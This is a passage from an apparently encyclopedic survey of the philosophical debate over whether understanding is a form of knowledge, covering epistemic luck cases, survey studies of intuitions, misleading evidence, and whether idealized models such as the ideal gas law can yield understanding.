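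Morita and Hu nearly agree about simple cases. Morita accepts that a low level of understanding often amounts to knowledge of the cause, and Hu does not claim that such knowledge is enough for sophisticated understanding. They disagree about how much harder questions show. In another of Morita's examples, Bob has learned that typhoons in the northern hemisphere turn counterclockwise because of the Earth's rotation, and he can say what would happen if the Earth did not rotate. A harder question is whether bathwater in the same hemisphere would also drain counterclockwise. Morita thinks someone who really understands the typhoons would realise, even without being taught this, that the Earth's rotation has a noticeable effect only on a very large scale. Many people who have learned about typhoons would get the bathwater question wrong. Morita admits that the standard is high, and that it is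 hard to say which questions a person must be able to answer.

### Grimm's richer knowledge

Grimm accepts that understanding involves the ability to answer what-if questions, but concludes that it is still a kind of knowledge, though a richer one. In 2006 he attributed this richness to the attitude of the person who understands. He modelled that attitude on a priori knowledge, in which a person sees that a sum must be correct rather than just accepting that it is.

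By 2014 Grimm had changed his emphasis from the attitude to its object. He holds that someone can know a cause by grasping the dependence itself, and that this knowledge is enough for understanding. He describes a father who knows that his son has hives and difficulty breathing, and that the boy has just eaten peanuts, but does not connect the two. On what Grimm calls the "propositional model", the father needs one more piece of knowledge, that the boy is ill *because* he ate the peanuts. Grimm thinks that Pritchard and Hills have only this model in mind when they argue that knowing the cause is not enough for understanding.

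Grimm supports this by pointing out that Laurence BonJour, a leading defender of a priori knowledge, changed his mind about what we grasp a priori. BonJour had assumed that we grasp propositions, but he called this a serious mistake after Paul Boghossian argued that assenting to statements, however many, never amounts to seeing how things are necessarily related. BonJour now thinks that when someone sees that nothing can be red and green all over at once, she primarily grasps how one colour excludes the other, and her belief in the statement derives from that grasp. Grimm thinks that we likewise primarily grasp causal relations, and that our beliefs in statements about them are derivative.

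Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, calls this proposal ingenious but rejects it. He thinks accounts of understanding as knowledge of causes fail because some people have the relevant knowledge without understanding, and others understand without having it. Grimm has an answer to the first objection, since the child who hears about faulty wiring lacks the richer knowledge. The second is harder for him to answer, because if someone can understand by a kind of luck that rules out knowledge, requiring a richer kind of knowledge does not solve the problem.

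Another worry is that Grimm explains too little about what grasping is. He counts it as an ability because people who grasp a dependence can typically answer what-if questions about it. Sullivan instead holds that a person's abilities allow her to grasp things correctly, as Mel's eyesight allows him to form a true belief about the traffic light. She leaves open whether what is grasped is a statement. Morita avoids questions about grasping by identifying understanding with the acquired abilities, without any separate act of grasping.

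Grimm's view is also hard to classify. Hannon lists him with the reductionists because he says understanding is knowledge, while Sullivan lists him with the non-reductionists because he says it takes more than knowledge *that* something is the case. Both descriptions are accurate. Grimm agrees with Hills that someone who hears the cause from a reliable source may still not understand, and their remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call what that person lacks knowledge.

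### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Pritchard and J. Adam Carter group understanding why with know-how because they regard both as achievements. But philosophers disagree about what know-how is. Intellectualists, including Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, hold that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact about a way of doing it. On this view, a potter who knows how to centre clay knows that a certain way of moving her hands is a way for her to centre clay. Anti-intellectualists, following Gilbert Ryle, deny that know-how reduces to knowledge of facts.

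Habgood-Coote notes in *Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions* that the standard linguistic account of sentences about knowing how supports intellectualists. But they have difficulty explaining why know-how is so practical. Someone could watch a potter and learn that *this* is a way to centre clay, yet be hopeless at doing it. Intellectualists usually reply that the potter thinks of the same fact in a practical way, an idea Habgood-Coote calls somewhat obscure.

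If the intellectualists are right and Hills's abilities are know-how, those abilities consist in knowing facts, and reductionists can accept all six. But they could not say that everyone who knows the reason understands, because the man who memorised the sentence about charity does not think of the relevant facts in the practical way. If Ryle's followers are right, understanding involves something besides knowledge of facts. That would refute Sliwa's attempt to explain all understanding by propositional knowledge, but not the view that know-how is a form of knowledge and that understanding is partly knowing that and partly knowing how.

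Sullivan thinks that neither side in the dispute about understanding has to settle whether know-how is knowledge of facts, because Hills's abilities are not know-how. But she reaches this conclusion by associating know-how with practical tasks such as making a vase. Knowing how to do long division in one's head also seems to be know-how, and drawing the right conclusion about a lonely neighbour or a flat ammonia molecule is more like doing long division than making a vase. If mental skills of this sort count as know-how, then whether know-how is knowledge of facts does matter to the dispute.

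## Can someone understand through luck, without knowing?

The child who hears about the faulty wiring and the pupil with the proof are meant to be examples of people who know something without understanding it. Philosophers looking for the opposite case, a person who understands why something is so without knowing why, have mainly considered people who are right by luck.

### The one accurate book

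Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a woman who has read a book about the Comanches, a Native American people who dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth to the late nineteenth century. She can answer any question about how they did it from memory, without guessing. But most other books on the subject are full of mistakes, and she had no reason to prefer the one she picked up. If she had read a different book, almost all her beliefs about the Comanches would have been false.

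Many philosophers would deny that she knows what she has read, because she resembles the driver in an example that Alvin Goldman made famous. The driver sees a barn and believes it is one. He is right, but most of the other "barns" in the area are painted fronts that he could not have told from real ones. On the usual view, he does not know that it is a barn, because he could easily have been wrong.

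Kvanvig thinks the reader still understands why the Comanches dominated the plains. Once her beliefs are true, he says, understanding depends on what is "internal to cognition", namely whether she sees how the facts explain one another. He adds that we can sensibly call her lucky to understand the Comanches at all, but not lucky to know about them, because knowledge excludes this kind of luck.

Kvanvig says the same about a stranger case from Richard Foley. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble a man who has true beliefs about almost everything. Foley thought this "Swampman" would know a great deal, but Kvanvig thinks he would understand a great deal without knowing any of it.

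### Albert's vase and Becky's chestnut

Grimm replies with two examples in which luck seems to rule out understanding as well as knowledge. In the first, the CIA slips a hallucinogen into Albert's coffee. Albert hallucinates his dog bumping into a table and knocking off a vase, and by coincidence this is what is happening in front of him. He correctly believes that the vase fell because the dog bumped the table. But the drug could just as easily have made him see a cat or a Frisbee hitting the table, and he would have believed that instead. Grimm concludes that Albert doesn't understand why the vase fell.

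In the second example, Becky walks into a blacksmith's shop and sees him bring his hammer down on a chestnut, which shatters. She concludes that the hammer broke it, and she is right. But the blacksmith usually heats the anvil until chestnuts explode by themselves, and for fun he times his swing so that the hammer only grazes each one as it bursts. Today he forgot to heat the anvil. On almost any other day, Becky would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm thinks that she doesn't understand why the chestnut shattered, just as Goldman's driver doesn't know that he is looking at a barn.

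Grimm points out that Kvanvig could accept both verdicts and still be right, because he needs only one example of a person who understands without knowing. Grimm therefore returns to the Comanche book and separates two things that could be wrong. A *source* is good if it is more likely than not to be accurate on the subject. A person's *surroundings* are good if most of the sources within easy reach are good. Someone who asks for directions at a crossroads where only one of twelve people knows the way is in bad surroundings, even if she happens to ask that one person.

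Kvanvig and Grimm give these verdicts on what is possible in each combination:

| | Good surroundings | Bad surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| **Good source** | Kvanvig: knowledge and understanding<br>Grimm: knowledge and understanding | Kvanvig: understanding without knowledge<br>Grimm: knowledge and understanding, though not in every case |
| **Bad source** | Kvanvig: understanding without knowledge<br>Grimm: neither | Kvanvig: understanding without knowledge<br>Grimm: neither |

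### When the source is bad

Grimm defends his verdicts on bad sources by inventing an explanation for the book to give: the Comanches lived by barter, barter makes people competitive and cunning, and these traits win battles. Suppose all of this is true, but the author based the claim about barter on a single example. Grimm thinks the author doesn't understand why the Comanches dominated the plains, and he finds it hard to see how a reader could then learn to understand it from that author.

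If the book contains only facts and the reader works out the explanation herself, the achievement looks more like her own. But the author might have made up every claim and happened to get them all right. Grimm grants that the reader would still achieve something by fitting the claims together, but denies that she would come to understand why the Comanches dominated the plains. He also imagines lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of an accurate book. Its reader might learn how the parts of the story fit together, but nothing about the actual Comanches.

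Two later writers discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defend lucky understanding against such examples. Morris rejects the assumption that readers cannot gain understanding from an author who lacks it. An example from Jennifer Lackey suggests that he is right. Stella, a creationist teacher, does not believe in evolution but teaches it accurately because her professional standards require it. Her pupils could come to understand evolution even if she doesn't. But Stella is a reliable source, and Lackey thinks that her pupils also come to *know* what she teaches. So the example corrects one step in Grimm's argument, but it doesn't show that anyone can understand by relying on a bad source.

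Rohwer objects that the examples seem convincing only because everything the person believes comes from one bad source, whereas people often piece an explanation together from several. Someone might learn from a chemist how damp air rusts iron, then hear from a man who is only guessing, correctly, that the air in a particular shed was damp. On Rohwer's view, luck in part of what she believes need not spoil her understanding of why an iron bar in the shed rusted. A reductionist can reply that she understands how damp air rusts iron, but also knows it. Whether she understands why this bar rusted depends on the guess, and Rohwer and Grimm judge that case differently.

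### Hawthorne's six children

Kvanvig's best case is a reader who happens to pick up an accurate book among inaccurate ones. Grimm agrees that she understands but argues that she also knows. He borrows an example from John Hawthorne, who imagines giving six children a book each and asking them to look up the capital of Austria. Only one book gives the right answer, "Vienna", and the others give wrong answers such as "Belgrade" and "Lisbon". Hawthorne finds that when people are asked which child knows the capital, they don't answer "none of them" but pick the child who read "Vienna", even though that child got the right book by luck.

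Grimm thinks onlookers are impressed by a way in which the child was *not* lucky. She got this book by luck, but its author did not write "Vienna" by luck. If the author had found the answer with an Ouija board, we would be much less inclined to say that the child knows it.

Hawthorne also says that if you had bet five dollars that a certain child knew the capital, you would settle the bet as soon as you learned whether the child believed it was Vienna, without asking where the belief came from. This helps Grimm less than it may seem to, because you would settle it the same way if the child had used the Ouija board. People sometimes say "she knows the answer" when they mean only that she has the right answer, and the onlookers may be speaking just as loosely.

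Grimm accepts that bad surroundings can sometimes prevent knowledge. Suppose that before finding the accurate book on the Comanches, you had read twenty books on other subjects, all full of lies, and believed them. We would then hesitate to say that you know about the Comanches. But he thinks we would hesitate just as much to say that you understand them, so these cases do not show a difference between knowledge and understanding. The same point may explain why he judges Becky more harshly than he judges Kvanvig's reader, since she will keep misjudging chestnuts in the same way if she stays in the shop.

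### The real fire officer and the fake one

Duncan Pritchard takes a position between Kvanvig and Grimm by distinguishing two kinds of luck. In cases of *intervening* luck, something goes wrong between the fact and the belief, but the belief turns out to be true by chance. For example, a man sees a rock that looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field, and there happens to be one hidden behind the rock. In cases of *environmental* luck, nothing goes wrong, but something easily could have, as with the driver and the barn. Pritchard holds that both kinds rule out knowledge, but only intervening luck rules out understanding.

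The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Pritchard's main example. Your house has burned down, and you ask a fire officer why. The officer gives you the correct cause, but everyone else nearby is only dressed as a fire officer and would have told you something false. Pritchard says you understand why your house burned down, because you got the facts from a real officer in the right way. If you had asked someone in costume who happened to guess the cause, you would not understand. So he agrees with Grimm that a lucky guess from a bad source doesn't give you understanding, and with Kvanvig that a good source can, even when you could easily have asked a bad one.

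Alison Hills has a similar example, which Sliwa quotes in *Understanding and Knowing*. Your school has handed out very inaccurate history textbooks, and by chance you have the only accurate copy. You read that Stalin was responsible for the deaths of millions of people and conclude that he was evil. Hills thinks that you don't know that he killed millions, and so don't know why he was evil. But she thinks you can still understand why he was evil, because your belief about why is correct and you have the abilities that understanding requires, which don't depend on how you got the book.

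Kvanvig, Pritchard, Hills and Grimm all accept that a person can understand something through a reliable source even if she could easily have picked an unreliable one. They disagree about whether she also knows it, and so about whether the case shows understanding without knowledge.

### Sliwa's surgeon and the lucky detective

Sliwa argues that it does. In her example, a surgeon called Jane takes a journal from a stack and reads that a new treatment for hepatitis B works much better than existing ones because it targets a particular protein in the virus. The article is accurate, but she would have read in any other journal in the stack that the treatment was no better than the others. According to Kvanvig, Pritchard and Hills, Jane understands why the drug works but does not know why.

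The sentence "Jane understands why the drug works, but she doesn't know why it works" sounds like a contradiction to Sliwa. She thinks the best explanation is that understanding why entails knowing why.

"It's snowing, but I don't know that it is" could easily be true, and it sounds odd only because nobody could sensibly assert it. The oddness disappears when the same words follow an "if": "If it's snowing but I don't know that it is, there is something I don't know." Sliwa points out that "If Jane understands why the drug works but doesn't know why it works, there is something she doesn't know" still sounds wrong. This suggests that the problem lies in what the words mean and not merely in the oddness of asserting them.

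A critic could answer that the sentence sounds wrong because people like Jane are rare, so we are used to inferring knowledge from understanding. Sliwa replies that such people are common. For example, a detective is about to charge a man with a violent past, since all the evidence points to him. On her last walk through the crime scene, she notices a tiny clue that she has missed several times, because a large spider crawls over it, and she catches the real murderer. A doctor makes the right diagnosis only because the patient happens to hold up a hand at an angle that shows a faint rash. Both could easily have ended up with misleading evidence and a false belief. Yet hardly anyone would deny that the detective knows who committed the murder.

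Sliwa concludes that a person can be lucky to get her evidence and still know what it shows. If the detective knows who did it, Jane knows why the drug works. Sliwa does not think this commits her to saying that Goldman's driver knows he is looking at a barn. She leaves it to theories of knowledge to explain how he differs from Jane, but suggests that Jane could not easily have been wrong if we describe her method narrowly enough. The detective's method was relying on this particular clue, not just "looking round the room", which could easily have misled her. Likewise, Jane relied on this particular study.

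The weak point is the comparison between Jane and the detective. If the spider had taken another path, the detective would have missed the clue, not found a false one that looked just like it. With different luck, Jane would have found a misleading article that looked as trustworthy as the one she read, and in this respect she is more like the driver. If describing the method more narrowly rescues Jane, it might seem to rescue the driver too, since he relied on the sight of this particular barn. The difference may be that Jane's article contains details about the drug that the misleading journals lack, while a painted front looks the same as a barn from the road.

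Sliwa mentions another reply reductionists could give, though she likes it less. They could accept that Jane doesn't know why the drug works and deny that she understands why. Jane would still understand medicine well in general, which may be what we have in mind when we credit her with understanding.

### What ordinary people say

Kvanvig and Grimm both appeal to how their examples strike us, so it matters how they strike people who have no theory to defend. In *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo ran five experiments with American adults recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read a short story and rated their agreement, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement), with statements such as "Becky understands why the chestnut exploded" or "Becky knows why the chestnut exploded".

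The first experiment used four versions of the chestnut story. In one, Becky was simply right, and in another, simply wrong. In the third, the "lucky environment" version, she was right on the one occasion when the hammer rather than the heat broke the chestnut. In the last, she had eaten a hallucinogenic plant, and her hallucination happened to match what was in front of her. Each participant read one version and rated either her knowledge or her understanding. The researchers excluded 132 people who got at least one comprehension question wrong, leaving 154.

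People rated lucky Becky about as highly as the Becky who was simply right. They rated hallucinating Becky clearly lower, near the middle of the scale, and the Becky who was wrong lowest. The ratings for "knows" and "understands" did not differ significantly in any of the four versions.

In the second experiment, 46 people rated both statements for either the lucky or the hallucinating Becky, to test whether seeing the statements together would bring out a difference, and it did not. The third experiment, with 80 people, compared Swampman with a man who had learned the same science in the usual way. Participants rated Swampman a little lower on both knowing and understanding.

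The fourth experiment used Kvanvig's example. Half of the 82 participants read about Rebecca, who was reaching for an inaccurate book on the Comanches when somebody else took it, so she settled for the only accurate one. The other half read a version in which she chose from a shelf of reliable books. All participants rated whether she knew why the Comanches dominated the plains, whether she understood why, and whether she knew and understood the history of their dominance. Luck made no significant difference to any of these ratings.

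In the last experiment, with 98 people, the book's author had hallucinated everything in it, and by coincidence it was all true. This time people gave Rebecca lower ratings for knowing why, for understanding why and for understanding the history. Only her ratings for *knowing* the history did not fall significantly. If anything, luck lowered the ratings for understanding more than those for knowledge, the reverse of what Kvanvig's view would lead us to expect.

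Wilkenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, and that failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one. But in five experiments, using examples from both philosophers, they never found that people treated understanding as more compatible with luck than knowledge is.

### What philosophers say

Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, also recruited philosophers, through philosophy blogs. They analysed answers from 448 of the 582 participants, each of whom read one of eight stories. Four of the stories concerned understanding why. In one, a scientist called Kate wants to know what caused a chemical reaction and picks up the nearest of several identical instruments. It correctly indicates oxygen. Somebody has tampered with all the others, which would have wrongly indicated hydrogen. In the matching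 story without luck, all the instruments work.

Taken together, participants rated Kate's understanding at 5.66 when she was lucky and 5.57 when she was not. Their ratings of her knowledge were 5.28 and 5.68, and this difference was not significant either. A second pair of stories gave similar results. The researchers then combined the two pairs and divided the participants by training. The average ratings were:

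| | Understands why, with luck | Understands why, without luck | Knows, with luck | Knows, without luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graduate degree in philosophy | 5.58 | 5.60 | 5.67 | 5.88 |
| Master's or doctorate in philosophy | 5.35 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 5.49 |

The participants with graduate degrees answered roughly as Pritchard would predict. Luck lowered their ratings for knowledge by about three-quarters of a point but did not lower their ratings for understanding. Carter and colleagues think these answers support the view that Carter and Pritchard had defended elsewhere, and that the other participants' answers count against it.

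Luck lowered the knowledge ratings of people with degrees, but it also slightly lowered the ratings of people without them. The statistical test did not show a greater effect on people with degrees, and even they leaned towards saying that the lucky person knew.

Answers also varied with how much expertise in epistemology people claimed, but in no consistent direction. Among the 24 who claimed high expertise, luck lowered ratings of both understanding (from 5.85 to 4.64) and knowledge (from 5.38 to 3.55), which is closer to Grimm's view than to Pritchard's. The 61 who claimed moderate expertise rated understanding higher when luck was present (5.58) than when it was absent (4.65).

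In another story, participants agreed more strongly that a man knew how to change a lightbulb when he had luckily picked the only accurate home-repair manual (average 5.80) than when all the manuals were accurate (4.93). The researchers found this almost inexplicable. If ratings can move in a direction that no theory predicts, small differences between them are weak evidence about what knowledge or understanding is.

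### How far intuitions can settle the matter

Ordinary judgments matter because philosophers on both sides claim to describe a state that people already recognise. If Kvanvig means what ordinary speakers mean by "understand", it counts against him that they don't distinguish understanding from knowing in the cases where he does. When luck is environmental, as with the Comanche book, most people say that the lucky person both understands and knows, and Grimm and Sliwa agree.

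But the same people would probably also say that Goldman's driver has knowledge, and many epistemologists think this is a mistake. Philosophical training may make people better at noticing how easily someone could have been wrong. Or it may just teach them the accepted answer, since anyone with a graduate degree in philosophy has probably discussed the fake barn case in a seminar. The survey results are consistent with both possibilities.

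We can't settle this by asking what the words "know" and "understand" are for either, because, as Wilkenfeld and colleagues observe, any pattern of use could serve some purpose. We might say that people who are right by luck neither know nor understand, in order to pick out those who would also be right in similar situations. Or we might use "understands" to praise someone for thinking well with the evidence she had, and "knows" to mark that her evidence was properly connected to the facts. The second usage would fit Kvanvig's view that someone can understand through luck without knowing.

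Kvanvig also argues, without relying on examples, that if understanding consists in seeing how true beliefs fit together, there is no obvious reason to add a condition about where the beliefs came from. Wilkenfeld and colleagues note that most theories of understanding, including Wilkenfeld's own, have no such condition. This supports Kvanvig, but only if those theories are right about Albert. A theory that implies that he understands why the vase fell has a problem, and the obvious fix is to require that he not be right by accident.

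### Can misleading evidence destroy knowledge but not understanding?

Knowledge needs good grounds as well as some protection from luck. Dellsén argues in *Understanding without Justification or Belief* that understanding doesn't need good grounds. His examples involve misleading evidence, which can take away a person's right to be confident in something true.

Alice has failed every school assignment this year. When she first meets geometry, she has a gift for it and proves Pythagoras's theorem without help from a teacher or a book. To her, the proof feels no different from her earlier attempts at new subjects, all of which failed. She has good reason to think that she has gone wrong again, so she is not justified in believing that the proof is correct. But Dellsén thinks that she clearly understands the theorem, because she sees how each step follows from the ones before.

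Bernie, a retired mechanic, reads in the newspaper that a convicted swindler is on his way to town and that nobody should believe him. The swindler's car breaks down outside Bernie's house. Bernie hears him describe what the car did just before it stopped and concludes that the timing belt has broken. Both the description and the diagnosis are correct. Bernie isn't justified in believing the diagnosis, because he has good reason not to trust the swindler. Dellsén thinks Bernie still understands what is wrong with the car.

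Dellsén describes a way to construct more such cases, which is to start with someone who understands something and add evidence that makes her belief unreasonable but has nothing to do with the explanation itself. Alice's marks are not part of the proof, for example, and the swindler's character has nothing to do with what happened to the engine. Hills gives a related example. You have concluded from an accurate book that Napoleon was a great leader. A history teacher you trust tells you that he was not, purely out of irrational dislike, and you ignore the teacher. Hills thinks that you still understand why Napoleon was great, although you had good reason to change your mind.

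One objection is that seeing how an explanation works always gives a person *some* justification, which the misleading evidence then outweighs. Dellsén answers that a person whose justification is outweighed is no longer justified. Since she still understands, understanding does not require being justified.

Bernie's case is the less convincing of Dellsén's two examples. He knows that a car that behaves as the swindler describes probably has a broken timing belt, and he understands why it would. But he has only the word of a known liar that *this* car behaved that way. He is in much the same position as the reader whose author invented facts about the Comanches that happened to be true. Anyone who agrees with Grimm about that reader will say that Bernie understands how a broken belt stops a car, but not why this car stopped.

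Alice's case needs a different reply, because she doesn't rely on anyone's word. A reductionist can question whether she has lost her knowledge. Nagel (2019), in *Losing knowledge by thinking about thinking*, reports that philosophers disagree about such cases. Some conclude that misleading evidence can undermine any basis for knowledge, while others hold that knowledge can be unreasonable. On the second view, Alice knows the theorem is true because she has proved it, even though it is unreasonable of her to trust the proof. She would then keep both her understanding and her knowledge. A reductionist who thinks she has lost her knowledge must say she no longer understands the theorem either, which is hard to believe of someone who can still explain every step.

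One objection Park (2018) raises in *Understanding without Justification and Belief?* is that if we separated understanding from justification and belief, we could no longer infer anything about the world from what we understand. If Bernie understands what is wrong with the car but has no good reason to believe that the belt is broken, his understanding gives him no reason to fetch a new belt.

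## Can understanding rest on false statements?

Alice, Bernie and the woman with the one accurate book about the Comanches all have true beliefs, and philosophers disagree only about whether they formed those beliefs in the right way. Knowledge requires truth as well as good grounds, so if a person could understand something through false statements, understanding would not be a kind of knowledge.

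Most philosophers think understanding cannot rest on false statements in simple cases of understanding why, such as the broken refrigerator. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one dissenter, Baker, who holds that to understand why something happened is to know what it is and make reasonable sense of it. Grimm objects that a self-proclaimed psychic who believes he made a stranger trip could then understand why the stranger tripped. The harder cases concern whole subjects, especially the sciences, where people often use statements they know to be false.

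### A child, an astronomer and a falling stone

Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and the Facts*, describes a second grader who believes that humans descended from apes. This is false, because humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. The belief is also central to the child's view of human evolution. But Elgin thinks the child has some grasp of evolution, and a better one than a child who thinks humans did not evolve.

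Elgin's other case is Copernicus, who thought the Earth travels round the Sun in a circle. Kepler later showed that the orbit is an ellipse, and physicists have since given up the idea of absolute space, so astronomers now describe only how the Earth and the Sun move relative to each other. Copernicus's central claim was false, yet his theory was a great improvement on Ptolemy's, which put the Earth at the centre. Elgin thinks people understood the planets better after each step, although nobody claims that astronomers have reached the final truth. A philosopher who holds that understanding requires truth seems to have to say that Copernicus did not understand at all how the planets move.

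Zagzebski goes further and suggests that a true belief can sometimes hinder understanding. According to a familiar law, an object falling in a vacuum speeds up by 32 feet per second every second. This leaves out the gravity of everything except the Earth. The Moon, for example, also pulls on the object, though about 300,000 times more weakly. Zagzebski thinks the full truth is so complicated that, for most purposes, we understand more by believing the simple law.

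If truth did not matter at all to understanding, a drugged person with coherent delusions would count as understanding events. It would also be hard to explain why people take back claims to understand, as when a student says she thought she understood a subject until she saw her grade.

A reductionist can accept Elgin's judgments about these cases and explain them by degrees of knowledge. Kelp holds that how well a person understands something depends on how close she is to complete knowledge of it. Copernicus was closer than Ptolemy because he was right that the Earth is a planet. The child has some knowledge too, since it is true that humans developed from earlier animals and are related to apes.

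For this reply to work, the child must *know* that she is related to apes, even though she may have inferred it from something false. People do seem to gain knowledge in this way. In an example from the philosopher Ted Warfield, a speaker counts 53 people in a room of 52 and concludes that his hundred handouts are enough. He knows that they are, because a small miscount makes no difference. Likewise, the child would be related to apes whether the common ancestor was an ape or only resembled one. Ross (2023) similarly argues in *The truth about better understanding?* that people can recover true beliefs from partly inaccurate theories, even when they do not realise the theories are inaccurate, and that this accounts for their progress.

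### Which beliefs are central?

Experts often have a few false beliefs about their subject, and we still say they understand it. Kvanvig therefore allows false beliefs on the periphery of a subject but requires the central ones to be true. On his view, a historian can understand the First World War while misdating a minor battle, though she would understand it slightly better without the mistake. This example does not separate understanding from knowledge, because she also knows a great deal about the war without knowing that date.

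The child and Copernicus are meant to be counterexamples, since their false beliefs are central. Whether the examples work depends on what "central" means, and Kvanvig admits that the distinction between central and peripheral beliefs is vague. Doyle, Egan and colleagues complain in *Non-Factive Understanding* that this makes his view almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can call any inconvenient falsehood peripheral. Moti Mizrahi proposes that the central statements are those for which scientists have specified the conditions under which they hold. Doyle and colleagues reply that a statement that holds only under very narrow conditions hardly applies to the subject and so seems peripheral.

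To decide whether a false belief is central or peripheral, it helps to ask what the person is trying to understand. Mars sometimes seems to move backwards against the stars because the Earth is overtaking it. Copernicus could understand this, since the exact shape of the orbits is peripheral to it. But he did not understand why Mars moves faster in some parts of its orbit than in others, because the ellipse is central to that explanation. This makes the distinction clearer for understanding why. It remains vague for understanding the solar system as a whole, because someone who wants to understand that has no single question in mind.

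### One mole of carbon dioxide

Most of the debate has been about the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure (P), volume (V), amount (n) and absolute temperature (T) using a constant, R. Physicists can derive the law by assuming that gas molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, which is false of every real gas.

The assumptions make the derivation short. Doyle and colleagues start from the partition function, which adds up all the states the gas could be in, giving more weight to the more probable ones. If the molecules do not affect one another, the number of positions open to each is proportional to the volume V, so the total for N molecules is proportional to V^N. The pressure is proportional to the temperature T multiplied by the rate at which the logarithm of this total grows with volume. That logarithm is N times the logarithm of V, plus terms that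 do not depend on volume, so it grows at the rate N/V. The pressure is therefore proportional to NT/V, as in the gas law. If the molecules do affect one another, the probable positions of each depend on where all the others are, and the calculation becomes far more complex.

The van der Waals equation, (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, corrects both assumptions. The constant a represents the attraction between molecules, and b the space they take up. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.59 and b about 0.0427 in the same units. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvins, the two equations give these pressures in atmospheres:

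| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.00 | 0.997 |
| 1 litre | 24.6 | 22.1 |
| 0.1 litres | 246 | about 70 |

When the carbon dioxide fills 24.6 litres, the ideal law is almost exactly right. It also gives the right answers to what-if questions, for instance that halving the volume would roughly double the pressure. In one litre, the space the molecules take up would by itself raise the pressure from 24.6 to 25.7 atmospheres, but their attraction lowers it by 3.6, to 22.1. The pressure from the ideal law is therefore about 11 percent too high. In a tenth of a litre, the ideal law gives more than three times the pressure that the van der Waals equation does. At that volume some of the carbon dioxide would have turned to liquid, which the ideal law cannot predict.

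Doyle and colleagues point out that philosophers have often confused the ideal gas law with the assumptions behind it. The law relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and contains no claims about molecules. Someone who uses it to understand the gas in the largest container relies on a statement that is only slightly false. But understanding why the law holds by using the assumptions means relying on something that does not seem even approximately true, since the assumption that molecules do not attract one another is false of more than a few of them.

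### Models as samples

In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) argues that a model's inaccuracies can help people understand. She calls a false model *felicitous* if its inaccuracy reveals something real that would otherwise be hard to see.

Elgin argues that a model works like a paint sample. A card of jonquil yellow in a hardware store has a certain colour and draws the customer's attention to it. The card is also small and rectangular, but the customer knows to disregard that. Elgin uses the term *exemplification* for the way the sample refers to some of its own features and not to others. Even if the printed shade is slightly off, the customer can learn from it what jonquil yellow looks like.

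Diagrams of the Earth's orbit work the same way. They usually show a noticeably flattened ellipse, although the orbit's short axis is only about one part in 7,000 shorter than its long axis. A reader who takes the diagram to show the exact shape will be badly wrong, but she learns something true if she takes it to show only that the orbit is an ellipse.

On Elgin's view, the ideal gas law exemplifies the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. A physicist reasons with the law and then applies the results to a real gas, which she treats as an ideal gas with distortions. If the results hold up, as they do when the gas occupies 24.6 litres, she has reason to think that the forces between its molecules are negligible under those conditions, but she does not conclude that they are absent.

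Elgin thinks the most accurate model is not always the best one to use. Physicists also have the virial equation, PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …, where k is another constant, B represents interactions between pairs of molecules, and C represents interactions among groups of three. Physicists can make the equation as precise as they like by adding terms. In a large container the extra terms are tiny, and Elgin thinks they would only distract someone who wants to see how pressure depends on volume.

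### Using a law without believing it

Pritchard replied to Elgin's earlier work that scientists can use the ideal gas law without believing it. Philosophers usually take the distinction between belief and acceptance from L. Jonathan Cohen. To *believe* a statement is to be disposed to feel that it is true when considering the matter. To *accept* it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise for some purpose. A lawyer who believes that her client is guilty can accept that he is innocent while preparing his defence. When doing a calculation, a physicist can similarly accept that molecules do not attract one another.

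Doyle and colleagues note that Elgin had drawn the same distinction three years before Pritchard's reply. The two sides therefore agree that competent scientists do not believe their idealizations, but disagree about whether accepting a falsehood is part of understanding or only a means to it. Hannon thinks it is only a means. He accepts that a simplified model can help people understand better than a fully accurate one, but says what they understand must still be true, or approximately true.

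Dellsén uses the distinction to argue that understanding does not require belief even when the theory is true. He imagines a physicist, Carrie, in a world where string theory is true. She explains natural phenomena with the theory as well as anyone, but she doubts its methods and so does not believe it is even approximately true. Dellsén says she understands the fundamental structure of her world.

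Hannon answers that Carrie's case does not show that someone can understand a thing without believing in it, because Carrie only fails to believe that string theory explains the world's structure. But this does not help anyone who thinks that understanding is knowing an explanation, because the explanation is what Carrie doesn't believe. They could instead say that she understands string theory, and what it would explain if it were true, but does not yet understand her world through it.

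If scientists believe something true whenever they accept an idealization, perhaps that true belief could provide all the understanding. Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, argues that a true statement can always replace the false one without loss. "Gas molecules have no size" is false, but it is true that their size does not matter at low pressures and high temperatures. Chemists also often treat the ideal gas law as a *limiting law*, which holds exactly only as the pressure approaches zero.

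Elgin objects that such qualifications mislead. She relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's advice that speakers should not give more information than their listeners need. A speaker who states that a law holds only in certain conditions suggests that it is useless elsewhere, and one who includes extra terms in an equation suggests that they matter.

Nawar replies that a speaker can correct these impressions, for example by adding that the law is a good rule of thumb elsewhere. He also argues that the impressions concern how people communicate, not what a person grasps. Elgin (2022) disagrees with this second point because she thinks people also *understand* better without irrelevant details. That seems right, but it favours short statements, not false ones. The true statement "attraction makes no difference here" is about as short as the false statement "there is no attraction".

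### What makes no difference

Strevens has a similar view of idealizations. He thinks that explaining something means identifying what made a difference to it. When a physicist sets the attraction between molecules to zero, she is in effect saying, correctly, that the attraction makes no difference to the behaviour she is explaining.

Carbon dioxide is an example. If someone halves its volume from 24.6 litres, the van der Waals equation gives a rise in pressure from 0.997 to 1.985 atmospheres. The attraction between molecules slightly affects the exact pressures, but the pressure would roughly double without it too.

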